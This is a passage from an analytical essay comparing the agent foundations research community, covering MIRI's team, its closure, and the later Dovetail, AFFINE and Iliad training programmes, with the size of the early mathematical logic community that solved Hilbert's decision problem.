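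Soares was writing about the projects begun in 2017, though people sometimes read this statement as MIRI giving up on agent foundations. Other research had continued alongside those projects, and the 2020 public work that MIRI considered most interesting was theoretical. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among one's hypotheses.

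In 2019 MIRI was optimistic that more staff would speed up its new projects. It nearly doubled its research team, and a year later its leaders gave up on their favourite project. The episode has some bearing on the shortage explanation because it shows that adding people doesn't guarantee progress, at least within three or four years. But this was one project, many of the recruits had little time to contribute, and outsiders can't examine most of the results.

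Agent foundations never got a comparable expansion. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described its support for the subject in 2021 and 2022 as smaller-scale and said the team had stayed the same size because nobody had tried to expand it. MIRI probably had the money to do so. It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to its 2024 end-of-year update. When Demski later sought his own funding, he asked for $144,000 a year, including health insurance. At that rate, ten more researchers would have cost $1.44 million a year, about a quarter of MIRI's spending in its lowest-spending year. MIRI's priorities largely determined the team's size by then, whatever had limited it in 2015.

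### The end of the team

MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023, this time to policy and public communication. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with putting policy and communication ahead of research. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help in designing safety standards.

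In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time, given how quickly AI was improving. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it legally part of MIRI as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided on a complete separation. They still praised the team's work.

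Readers questioned the decision in the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. One pointed out that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems it thought people needed to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. The employee did think it was good that the field existed. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but changed their mind after talking to the team. This commenter now thought the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose their problems freely, than in one whose leaders did not believe in their work.

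That organisation was slow to appear. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only fairly small sums. One of the people involved later wrote that the work still had no new home and that researchers would probably have to apply for funding separately. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research, which would pay for little more than one researcher at the rate Demski was asking.

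Demski's case shows how much time the change took. In August 2024, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month. Discussions about the team's future, and then grant and job applications, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay a monthly subscription, and it eventually brought in about $2,000 a month. The SFF gave him $10,000 but turned down his full application. He then found a private donor willing to give about $100,000, and they spent roughly six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer it.

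He kept working on tiling agents, the problem of trusting a successor. In his Manifund request he wrote that everyone else he knew of who had worked on it had moved on, apart from students he was about to take on. Tiling had been a main topic of MIRI's agenda, so the closure of a single team left only one experienced researcher on a central problem.

Some of his former colleagues stayed in research. Sam Eisenstat developed a mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, and he and Garrabrant co-wrote with others a paper on cause and effect at different levels of abstraction, which Arb Research's review lists under *Natural abstractions*. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presented a theorem giving conditions under which two models of the same observations must have approximately the same hidden structure. AFFINE has turned to training newcomers,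 with a month-long seminar for thirty fellows where Demski was one of the mentors.

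## Conferences and fellowships since 2023

As MIRI's agent foundations team came to an end, other people were creating new ways to enter the field. Since 2023, researchers have had a small conference of their own, a larger one shared with neighbouring fields, and several programmes that teach newcomers or pay them to do research. These conferences and programmes now reach far more people each year than MIRI's team ever employed, but very few pay anyone for longer than a few months.

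### The conferences

The meeting closest to the old MIRI agenda takes place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited applications for 30 to 40 places at a five-day conference in March 2025. Attendance was free, but the organisers could not help with travel or accommodation. Many of the suggested topics, such as logical counterfactuals, embedded agency and updateless decision theory, would have suited a MIRI workshop ten years earlier. One commenter praised the 2023 conference. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes the March 2026 meeting as the third in the series, with about 35 attendees planned.

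These are all planned sizes, and the organisers have not published attendance figures for any of the three meetings. If the 2026 conference filled up, it had more than twice as many attendees as the field has full-time equivalents, based on the middle estimate of about 15.5. Both numbers can be right, because a student or a philosopher can spend a week at a conference without working in the field. The planned size hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence about whether interest was growing, because applicants competed for limited places.

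Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, also runs a larger conference called ILIAD. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in 2024, according to Iliad (2025). For the second, in August 2025, Iliad gave only a round figure of more than 100. It had listed Scott Garrabrant, a central member of MIRI's old team, among those who confirmed they would come. Iliad's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* set a target of 150 to 200 attendees for August 2026, and no attendance figure has followed.

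Agent foundations itself may not have grown despite the larger numbers, because it is one of six topics that Iliad named for the 2026 conference. The others include singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. If attendees were split equally among the six topics, about 25 to 33 would be there for agent foundations, roughly as many as at Carnegie Mellon, though the real split may be quite different.

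A conference adds little research time. Thirty-five people meeting for five days spend 175 working days, or about three-quarters of a researcher-year. A conference's main value must therefore come from what the participants do for each other afterwards, such as checking proofs. Iliad tried to organise some of this help by publishing conference proceedings, because it thought academic journals were not a good place to publish long-term, mathematical alignment research.

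The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. Iliad had asked each person who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Iliad had worried most about getting enough submissions, but it received enough. The bottleneck, at least in that first attempt, was getting the right person to read each paper carefully. A field can therefore have over a hundred people in one building and still struggle to reach the checking threshold on a particular paper. For the second issue, Iliad offered reviewers about $200 for a useful report and about $400 for an exceptional one, and aimed to finish within two months.

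### How long a newcomer needs

Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, offers the best evidence on how long people take to become useful. Altair first led a group of newcomers in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, where people join a researcher's project for about three months. The group spent most of that time learning the background, which left little for research. In September 2024 he advertised a paid version, funded by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that backs work on risks from AI.

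Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow joined from his camp group without reapplying. He turned some applicants down because they seemed to want any job related to AI, or because their interests were too far from his. Others did not know enough mathematics, or were so advanced that he didn't think he could help them. The applicants impressed him, and he would have liked more money to give out. The group could therefore have been larger, though it would also have needed more supervision.

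Dovetail's *Contributors* describes two of the fellows as undergraduates, one as a master's student in applied mathematics, and the fourth, Alfred Harwood, as having a PhD in physics. Altair paid them $25 an hour and had spent about $24,000 on their wages by mid-February 2025, enough for about 960 hours of work. At 2,000 hours to a full-time year, the whole fellowship amounted to just under half a researcher-year. Four people working full time for three months would have worked about twice as many hours, so the fellows averaged about half-time.

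They wrote four explainers of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes several explainers of theorems about when a successful agent must contain a model of its surroundings. It also includes a new version of the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that people often summarise as saying that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Dovetail's version covers a controller with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

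Altair attributed the lack of papers mainly to the fellows having no publishable results yet. Comparable programmes do produce papers in three months, but he thought they mostly ran experiments, where even a disappointing result can be written up as a paper, or had a leader with smaller projects ready to hand out. He also partly blamed his own skills, saying he had not produced a result himself in three years of research.

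It probably didn't help that Altair let each of the four fellows choose the project that interested them most. They chose four different projects, so they collaborated less, and Altair could not follow the technical details of all four. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy with a shared project. The group was about as large as MIRI's research team in 2015, but its members were working on too many different projects to check and build on each other's work.

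Still, half a researcher-year is a very small test. Even in a field that produced an important result for every two or three researcher-years, most efforts of this size would produce none. The fellowship is more useful as evidence about training time. This was Altair's second group, with different people, and the fellows again spent most of the three months getting up to speed. Altair extended the fellowship by four months so that they could use what they had learned.

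In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail's project as one of 15 with budgets of up to £500,000, along with Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Dovetail used the money to offer ten-week fellowships that it could extend to a year, at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. The selection process was longer than before. Applicants went through three interviews and received £200 to write a project proposal, which was supposed to take six to ten hours. Dovetail had planned for about four to six people, and at least seven took part.

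Dovetail now estimated that newcomers needed about six weeks to get up to speed, half of Altair's earlier estimate of three months. The two estimates may describe the same amount of work, because the first cohort's 960 hours come to 240 per fellow, or six 40-hour weeks. Both are the organisers' impressions, and nobody has tested what fellows understand by the end of that time. If six weeks is right, a ten-week fellowship leaves four weeks for research. Dovetail warned applicants that results on its questions seemed to take longer than ten weeks.

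### A paper in three months

Santiago Cifuentes joined as a fellow in November 2025 and released *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* in February 2026 (Cifuentes, 2026). The paper extends a theorem by Richens and colleagues on whether an agent that is good at many tasks must contain a model of its world.

An agent acts in a world with finitely many states and can reach any state from any other. One state has a button that turns on a light with probability *p* when pressed, and an outside observer wants to find out *p*. The observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. In *n* presses, the light must come on at most *k* times if the agent starts with action *a*, or more than *k* times if it starts with action *b*. After that first action, the count depends on luck, so a capable agent chooses whichever goal is more likely to succeed.

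The observer asks again with other values of *k* and notes where the agent's choice switches. If *n* is 100 and the switch comes near 30, then *p* is about 0.3. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can build a model of the whole world from the agent's choices alone. The agent's behaviour therefore contains a model of its world, even if its designers didn't give it one.

Richens and colleagues had proved this for agents that never act at random and can always see which state they are in. Cifuentes dropped both conditions. The agent may now randomise, as long as its chance of success on every goal is more than half that of the best possible agent. An agent at exactly half could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. The error in the estimate of *p* shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

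The original theorem requires the agent to be good at an enormous number of complicated goals. Cifuentes found that much simpler ones are enough if the agent does not randomise. The observer offers a choice between getting the light *r* times out of *r* presses and getting no light in *s* presses. If an ideal agent prefers the first, then

$$p^r \ge (1-p)^s$$

Each such choice rules out some values of *p*. Trying many values of *r* with *s* fixed soon leaves only a narrow range, and the error now shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than before.

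Cifuentes pointed out that the extension to agents that can't see everything is weaker than it may sound. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first move, it can do as well as any other agent by acting at random, because it has unlimited time to reach the button. It only has to know which of the two goals is more likely. If slow success counted for less than quick success, the theorem might no longer hold.

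*General Agents Contain World Models* is still evidence that newcomers can contribute within a few months. But Cifuentes had unusual advantages. Dovetail's advertisement had already proposed looking for more plausible goals that would give the same result, and the proof for agents that randomise uses the same strategy as the original. Someone else had already found the right definitions, so a good mathematician could get to work. Most of agent foundations still lacks such definitions, and solving a well-defined problem in three months doesn't show how long it takes to find them.

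The paper found readers outside alignment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about using language models as world models for AI agents, had cited it by June 2026. Other members of the cohort worked on explainers and smaller questions. Dovetail's talks scheduled for early 2026 included an introduction to computational mechanics, a survey of the idea that rewards can express any goal, and an argument that robust agents of a certain simple kind must have some internal structure. If seven fellows each worked between half-time and full-time for ten weeks, the cohort put in 0.7 to 1.3 researcher-years. One paper is a reasonable return for that effort, but a single paper is not enough to separate the programme's effect from the author's ability. *Research Fellowship (2026)* advertises another ten-week round, this time only for people based in Britain.

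### Teaching larger groups

AFFINE, the network that supporters of MIRI's former researchers set up, decided not to ask newcomers for research. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed bringing about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Applicants needed strong technical or similar skills but no knowledge of AI safety. The organisers didn't expect promising research within the month. They wanted more people who understood the alignment problem well enough to work on it, explain it to governments or start organisations.

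A private donor covered the seminar's budget of $179,520, and thirty people took part. If spending matched the budget, the seminar cost about $6,000 per participant. The whole budget would have paid for fifteen months of Abram Demski's research at the rate he was asking. Whether the seminar was the better use of the money depends on how many participants go on to do useful work, and one good full-time researcher would probably justify the cost.

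AFFINE had to work around the same shortage of senior people that MIRI had faced ten years earlier. It recruited 19 mentors, including Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo, but some stayed for only part of the month. Participants did most of the teaching. They used an app to mark topics they could explain, and others could book sessions to learn about them. AFFINE said that most learning happened this way, and that having to explain an idea forces people to rethink it. The method scales well because each new participant is also a teacher. But beginners may pass misunderstandings on to each other, and AFFINE published no test of what anyone had learned.

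The organisers had trouble convincing participants that nobody would judge them on their output. Participants kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and produce it. The organisers eventually told them that they were there to think ambitiously about theory, and that nobody could make much progress on it in a month.

On a scale of one to ten, participants gave the seminar 9.1 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. A month later they were still in touch with 7.3 other participants on average. They can't have known much about long-term effects after a month, and people who enjoyed the seminar and made friends there are likely to rate it generously. AFFINE warned against paying much attention to the scores. The number of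 continuing contacts is more informative, because the field has few places where researchers can meet people to work with.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, argued in the comments on AFFINE's seminar proposal that newcomers use study as an escape. Even when linear algebra is hard, he argued, the student always knows what to do next, whereas a researcher has to keep going when there is no obvious next step. Mayer saw nothing in the proposal about how to teach that. Mateusz Bagiński, one of the organisers, replied that people first need to understand the problem and why earlier attempts failed. He wrote that AFFINE would put a lot of effort into the skills Mayer described but did not expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer thought the seminar was worth running anyway and became one of its mentors.

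The six weeks Dovetail cites seem to be the time Altair's fellows spent on Bagiński's first stage, understanding the problem. If Mayer, who disagrees with Bagiński, is right about the second stage, a newcomer who has caught up with the literature may still be years away from choosing a good problem of their own. Nobody has measured how long that takes. Altair's three years without a result suggest it can take a long time, though he also worked mostly without senior colleagues.

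Mayer thought only John Wentworth had seriously tried to teach these skills on a larger scale, through a stream of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. He thought Wentworth got a lot right but covered only some of the skills. PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety and has also supported agent foundations. Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, mentored by the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

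### The Iliad programmes

PIBBSS and Iliad piloted a joint research residency, which Iliad turned into two programmes in 2026, the Intensive and the Fellowship. Iliad described the Intensive as a month of taught coursework and the Fellowship as three months of mentored research. It ran the first round of the Fellowship with PrincInt. The Fellowship is mainly for people with a PhD or comparable experience in mathematics, physics or a related field.

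The Intensive accepted 16 of 40 applicants for its first cohort, in April 2026. Students studied for about six and a half hours a day over 20 days and received $5,000 towards travel and housing. Iliad mostly looked for mathematical ability, but an organiser told a reader that introductory calculus and probability, plus some self-taught linear algebra and analysis, would probably have been enough for the April cohort. The bar was therefore much lower than for MIRI's mostly doctoral-level recruits in 2015.

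Each of the 20 days covered one topic, and only one of the 20 was called "Agent Foundations". Four others belonged to the same cluster, on agency:

| Cluster | Days | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | Introduction, overview of the field |
| Learning | 5 | Deep learning, singular learning theory |
| Interpretability | 4 | Mechanistic interpretability, abstractions |
| Agency | 5 | Reinforcement learning, ideal agents, agent foundations |
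| Safety guarantees | 3 | Debate, hidden messages and backdoors |

Agent foundations in the narrow sense made up 5% of the course, and the whole agency cluster 25%. A student got about six and a half hours on agent foundations itself, compared with about 240 hours for each of Dovetail's first fellows. Someone could leave the Intensive with a good idea of whether they wanted to study agent foundations, but would still have almost all of the preparation ahead of them. Later courses may be balanced differently, because Iliad said it had more material than fits into a month and that the contents would vary.

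*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) offered four more Intensives and a second round of the Fellowship. Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship rounds, arguing that people should enter the field as early as possible because very powerful AI may arrive soon.

| Start in 2026 | Intensive | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4 weeks | |
| June | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| August | 3 weeks | |
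| September | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| October | 4 weeks | 11 weeks |
| November | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| December | | 14 weeks |

The November and December rounds of the Fellowship run into early 2027. Iliad expected three months to be long enough for substantial research, which is more optimistic than Dovetail's experience suggests. Both groups may be right, since Iliad's fellows are usually further along in their careers and many of its subjects have better-defined problems than agent foundations. Iliad hasn't published how many of its fellows work on agent foundations, so there is no good way to estimate how many researcher-years the Fellowship adds to the field.

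Six Intensives with 16 students each would have 96 places. If each course included one day on agent foundations, students would have spent a total of 96 days on it, or about two-fifths of a researcher-year. With 30 students per course, which Iliad considered possible, the total would still be under one researcher-year. Students spend all of that time learning, so it should not count as research effort in any comparison with early logic.

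### How many stay

No one has published follow-up data on how many people from any of these programmes still work on agent foundations. AFFINE surveyed its participants after a month, and Iliad's first students finished only this spring. Dovetail's first cohort is old enough to follow up, but it had only four members. Arb Research still listed all four under agent foundations in its 2025 review, which is promising, but the reviewers may have carried the names over from the year before, and being listed doesn't show that someone has a paid position.

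A few careers are easy to trace. Harwood took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024 and is listed as a speaker in the programme of talks for Dovetail's first fellowship. In 2025 he was leading Dovetail with Altair and was the named researcher on its ARIA grant. Altair had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar before he founded Dovetail. Bagiński went from PIBBSS to designing AFFINE's seminar. All three now spend part of their time training other people, which helps the field keep going but leaves them less time for research. Their careers are easy to trace because they run programmes, so they aren't typical. Some of AFFINE's participants were interested in policy or public communication and never meant to become researchers. AFFINE came to see that as an advantage, but these participants should not count as recruits to the field.

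If people stay in agent foundations for five years on average, the field loses about three full-time researchers a year. AFFINE's seminar, six Intensives of 16 students and a Dovetail cohort of seven add up to about 130 places. If just over 2% of those places led to full-time work in the field, they would replace the researchers who leave. The share of individuals needed is a little higher, because some people attend more than one programme.

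Paying the few who want to stay is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than finding people willing to attend. Dovetail can extend some fellowships to a year, but even the largest ARIA grant of this type, £500,000, would cover fewer than fourteen researcher-years at the fellows' rate, with nothing left to pay the group's leaders. AFFINE wanted to keep about ten of its participants on for another eleven months, and estimated that doing this well would cost about $1.6 million, including the seminar. In February 2026 it was still looking for the money, and after the seminar a longer fellowship was still only planned. For now, a newcomer who hopes to work on agent foundations for five years would have to win several short grants in a row.

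## How large the early mathematical logic community was

Most founders of mathematical logic taught mathematics or philosophy at universities, and several taught in secondary schools. They did logic in their remaining time and rarely lived on short grants. Their teaching jobs kept them in the field for decades, but also make the field's size hard to measure, because many more people wrote about logic than spent most of their time on it.

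Between the two world wars, roughly 60 people at a time were publishing on mathematical logic, and perhaps 20 of them worked mainly on it. Both numbers are estimates, since nobody seems to have published a headcount. Mathematical logic treats statements and proofs as objects that can be described exactly and studied with mathematics. Gottlob Frege gave the subject its modern form in *Begriffsschrift* (1879), which contained the first logical system able to handle statements such as "every number has a larger one". In 1936, Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* settled one of the field's central questions.

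### Counts and proxies

The largest published count, in Wagner-Döbler and Berg's *Regularity and irregularity in the development of scientific disciplines* (1994), covers about 50,000 publications on mathematical logic by about 15,000 authors from 1874 to the early 1990s. That period is too long for the total to be of much direct use, since most of those authors must have worked after the Second World War. Estimating the size of the early community from the total by assuming a steady growth rate would be risky, because Wagner-Döbler and Berg found that some areas of logic grew exponentially and others did not.

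A better source is the bibliography of symbolic logic by Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, which takes up nearly a hundred pages in the first volume of the Journal of Symbolic Logic (1936). It covers work from Leibniz in 1666 to the end of 1935 and numbers the authors in order of their first publication. According to the journal's list of misprints, author 355 is on page 198 and author 443 is on page 209, an average of eight new authors a page. At that rate, the numbering reaches about 500 by the last page, 216. The true number may be somewhat higher, because recent authors had published less and took up less space.

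The numbering also shows how quickly new authors entered the field. Kurt Gödel, whose first paper came out in 1930, is number 418. If about 50 authors came before Frege, logic gained around seven new authors a year from 1879 to 1929 and around 14 a year from 1930 to 1935. *Remembering William Goffman* (Harmon, 2008) reports that the information scientist William Goffman plotted the publications in Church's bibliography and found peaks in 1892, 1907 and 1932.

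Five hundred is too high as a count of logicians, because the bibliography counts a philosopher who wrote one article about Boole's algebra the same as Gödel. But it leaves out students and assistants who published nothing, and people whose work on the foundations of mathematics used little symbolic logic. Church also missed some works, and he published a long list of additions and corrections in 1938.

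The Association for Symbolic Logic is another proxy for the community's size. According to Ducasse and Curry (1962), in *Early history of the Association for Symbolic Logic*, it grew out of a conversation early in 1934 between two philosophers at Brown University, C. J. Ducasse and C. A. Baylis. According to *Addendum to early history of the Association for Symbolic Logic*, the philosopher Paul Weiss also wanted something like it. That April he published a letter titled "A Home for Logic", in which he complained that papers on the subject were scattered.

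The association's first list of officers and members, which closed on October 11, 1936, fills four pages of the journal. If each page held 40 to 60 names with their addresses, the association had 160 to 240 members. The list includes people who did no research, because anyone interested could join. It also underrepresents Europe, where most of the important work had been done and logicians had less reason to join a new American society.

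Counting contributors to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* gives far too low a figure for the size of the community, because European logicians had long had other places to publish, such as *Fundamenta Mathematicae* in Warsaw and *Mathematische Annalen* in Germany. Only seven people, all working in the United States, wrote research articles for the 1936 volume: Church, Arnold Emch, Frederic Fitch, C. I. Lewis, Emil Post, W. V. Quine and Barkley Rosser. The second volume (1937) added Paul Bernays, Haskell Curry, Abraham Fraenkel and Raphael Robinson, among others.

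### Where logicians worked

Before the First World War, logic had few centres. Frege taught mathematics at Jena and attracted hardly any students to his logic. Giuseppe Peano had a group of collaborators in Turin who rewrote parts of mathematics in his notation. Bertrand Russell met Peano at a congress in Paris in 1900, learned the notation and spent most of the next decade working with Alfred North Whitehead on *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Leopold Löwenheim, who proved one of the period's most important theorems in 1915, was a schoolteacher in Berlin.

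Göttingen became the main German centre for logic after David Hilbert, one of the world's most influential mathematicians, hired Paul Bernays as his assistant in 1917. Hilbert wanted to write all of mathematics as a formal system and prove, using only simple methods, that the system could never produce a contradiction. Bernays helped him prepare lectures on the subject, wrote them up and guided much of the students' research. Heinrich Behmann, Wilhelm Ackermann, Haskell Curry and Gerhard Gentzen all took doctorates there, but over 15 years, so only about three to five people worked on logic at Göttingen at any one time. Ackermann later taught at a secondary school and did research alongside that job. In 1933 the Nazis forced Bernays out of his post, and he moved to Zürich.

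Many people in Vienna discussed logic, but Gödel was almost the only one doing research in mathematical logic. Hans Hahn, who worked mostly in analysis, ran a seminar on *Principia Mathematica* and belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met regularly to discuss logic and science. Gödel attended the Circle's meetings and Rudolf Carnap's lectures on logic. He wrote his dissertation under Hahn, on a problem he found in a textbook by Hilbert and Ackermann. From 1929 he also took part in Karl Menger's mathematical colloquium, where he presented many short results.

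The largest group was in Warsaw. It began in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, where the philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski trained students to write clearly and argue precisely. Two of them, Jan Łukasiewicz and Stanisław Leśniewski, became professors in Warsaw around the end of the First World War. The university placed them in its faculty of mathematics and natural sciences, so mathematics students came to their lectures. Poland's mathematicians had also decided to concentrate on a few subjects in which a small country could become strong, including the foundations of mathematics.

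Students in Warsaw learned by working on open problems in seminars. In 1926 Łukasiewicz pointed out that mathematicians reason by making assumptions and seeing what follows, whereas the logical systems of the day started from axioms. He asked for a system closer to what mathematicians do. Stanisław Jaśkowski, then a student, found one and published a full version in 1934. Gentzen independently invented a similar system in Göttingen at about the same time. Mojżesz Presburger, a master's student who afterwards went to work in insurance, took up a problem from Alfred Tarski's seminar and proved that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication.

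Warsaw had about ten active logicians around 1930, including Tarski, Adolf Lindenbaum, Mordchaj Wajsberg and Bolesław Sobociński, and they knew each other's work well. When Łukasiewicz and Tarski summed up a decade of research on the logic of "and", "or" and "not" in 1930, they credited results to five people. Half the group was therefore enough to pass the checking threshold on that subject. But few of them had full-time research jobs. Tarski, who became one of the most famous logicians of the century, taught at a secondary school throughout the 1930s. He had hoped for a professorship in Lwów, but it went to Leon Chwistek.

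Princeton's group was smaller and younger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the list of Church's students striking, but most of them came too late to count here. Princeton University Library places Michael Rabin, Hartley Rogers and Dana Scott in the generation of the 1950s and 1960s. By 1936 Church had supervised only a handful of doctorates, including Stephen Kleene's and Barkley Rosser's, both in 1934. Kleene and Rosser learned logic by attending Church's lectures on a new system he was still developing, then testing what it could do. They proved that the original system was inconsistent. Church kept the consistent part, which became the basis of his most important results.

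Princeton also had visitors, including Gödel, who lectured at the neighbouring Institute for Advanced Study in 1934 while Kleene and Rosser took notes, and Bernays, who came in 1935. Bernays and Church wrote to each other between 1934 and 1937, and MacTutor's *Alonzo Church* cites a study by Wilfried Sieg that uses these letters to trace the background to Church's discoveries. A logician in a group of four could therefore get criticism from leading European logicians.

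### The decision problem

Hilbert's decision problem shows how few people a major result could involve. It concerns formulas such as

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,R(x,y)\;\to\;\forall y\,\exists x\,R(x,y)$$

If *R* means "likes", the formula means that if someone likes everybody, then everybody is liked by someone. It is valid because it remains true whatever *R* means and whoever the people are. The converse is not valid, since everybody may be liked by someone without any one person liking everybody. In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of this kind is valid. With such a procedure, a mathematician could find out whether a statement follows from a finite list of axioms without having to find a proof.

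Logicians already had procedures for special cases. Löwenheim had dealt with formulas about properties of single things, such as "is red", and Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel solved another case in 1928. Gödel's dissertation then proved that every valid formula has a proof. A search through all possible proofs will therefore eventually confirm any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, the search may never end, and the searcher will never know whether to give up. A full solution would also have to recognise the invalid formulas.

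In 1931 Gödel showed how to represent formulas and proofs by whole numbers, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about arithmetic. He used this to show that some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted in formal systems of the kind Hilbert wanted. His proof needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Rosser, one of the seven authors in the 1936 journal, removed that assumption in an article there.

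After that, many logicians suspected that the decision problem had no solution. To prove this, they needed an exact definition of a procedure. Church's surviving system, the lambda calculus, provided one by describing functions with rules for substituting one expression into another. Kleene found that it could express far more functions than anyone had expected. In his 1934 lectures, Gödel gave another definition, which used systems of equations and built on a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Church and Kleene proved that both definitions cover the same functions. Church then proposed that these are all the functions a person can calculate by following rules, and proved that none of them solves the decision problem.

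Turing, a 23-year-old in Cambridge, independently reached the same conclusion. He had heard about the problem in 1935 in lectures by the topologist Max Newman. He imagined a machine that moves along a paper tape, reads one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules. He gave each machine a number that encodes its table. Some machines print digits forever, while others get stuck.

Suppose a machine could tell, from any machine's number, whether that machine will get stuck. Turing could then design a machine H that goes through the numbers in order and picks out the machines that never get stuck. H prints the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never gets stuck either, so it eventually comes to its own number. If H is the *K*th machine on its list, it has to work out its own *K*th digit by repeating everything it has done so far, until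 it again reaches the point where it needs that digit. H can't get past this point, so it gets stuck. This is a contradiction, so no machine can carry out the test.

Turing used this to show that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. He then wrote a logical formula for each machine that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure that solved the decision problem could therefore tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do.

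Nine people contributed directly, by posing the problem or supplying definitions and results that led to the answer. The researcher-years in the table are guesses at how much time each spent on this line of work between 1928 and 1936.

| Person | Contribution | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Posed the problem | 1 |
| Ackermann | Posed it with Hilbert, solved a special case | 1 |
| Bernays | Prepared the lectures behind the textbook, solved a special case | 4 |
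| Herbrand | Suggested a definition of computable functions | 2 |
| Gödel | Completeness, coding by numbers, revised definition | 4 |
| Church | Lambda calculus, first published negative answer | 4 |
| Kleene | Range of the lambda calculus, equivalence of definitions | 3 |
| Rosser | Development of the lambda calculus | 3 |
| Turing | Machines, independent negative answer | 1 |
| Total | | 23 |

Even if every guess is too low by half, the total stays under 50. Emil Post could be a tenth name, but he is not in the table because nobody used his version in the proofs. In October 1936 he submitted a short paper to Church's journal that described almost the same machine as Turing's, though he had not seen Turing's work. He had also come close to Gödel's 1931 result ten years before Gödel but had not published it. Post's 1936 paper and Turing's suggest that several people could have taken the last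 step by then, and that adding more people would not have produced the answer much sooner.

The nine relied on many others, at least twelve of whom supplied earlier methods. Georg Cantor invented the argument that Turing adapted for H, and Richard Dedekind explained how to define functions step by step. Frege, Peano, Russell and Whitehead built the formal systems. Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem developed techniques very close to those in Gödel's dissertation. Behmann had worked on the decision problem before 1928, and John von Neumann had worked on Hilbert's search for consistency proofs. Schönfinkel and Curry had worked on a logic without variables, which Rosser took up in his dissertation.

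Another six mattered mostly as teachers or critics. L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician, rejected some standard forms of reasoning about infinity, and Hilbert developed his programme partly in reply. Hahn, Carnap and Menger taught Gödel or listened to his ideas, Oswald Veblen supervised Church, and Newman taught Turing. In May 1936 Newman wrote to Church that Turing had been working without supervision or criticism from anyone, and asked for help getting him to Princeton, where Turing arrived that autumn.

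That makes 27 people, nine of them directly involved. The total depends heavily on where one stops counting, since each of the other 18 had teachers and predecessors too. A more generous rule could easily bring it to 40, but any reasonable rule would exclude most of Church's 500 authors.

The community was large enough to catch mistakes. Church published a short paper on the decision problem in May 1936 and a correction in November. Bernays found errors in Turing's proof, and Turing fixed them in print. Church also tried to make checking routine. According to *Alonzo Church's JSL Reviews*, on John MacFarlane's website, he wrote or commissioned short reviews of virtually every article and book in the field from 1936 until 1979. One editor could hardly have started such a project in a field with thousands of active researchers.

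### Researcher-years from 1879 to 1936

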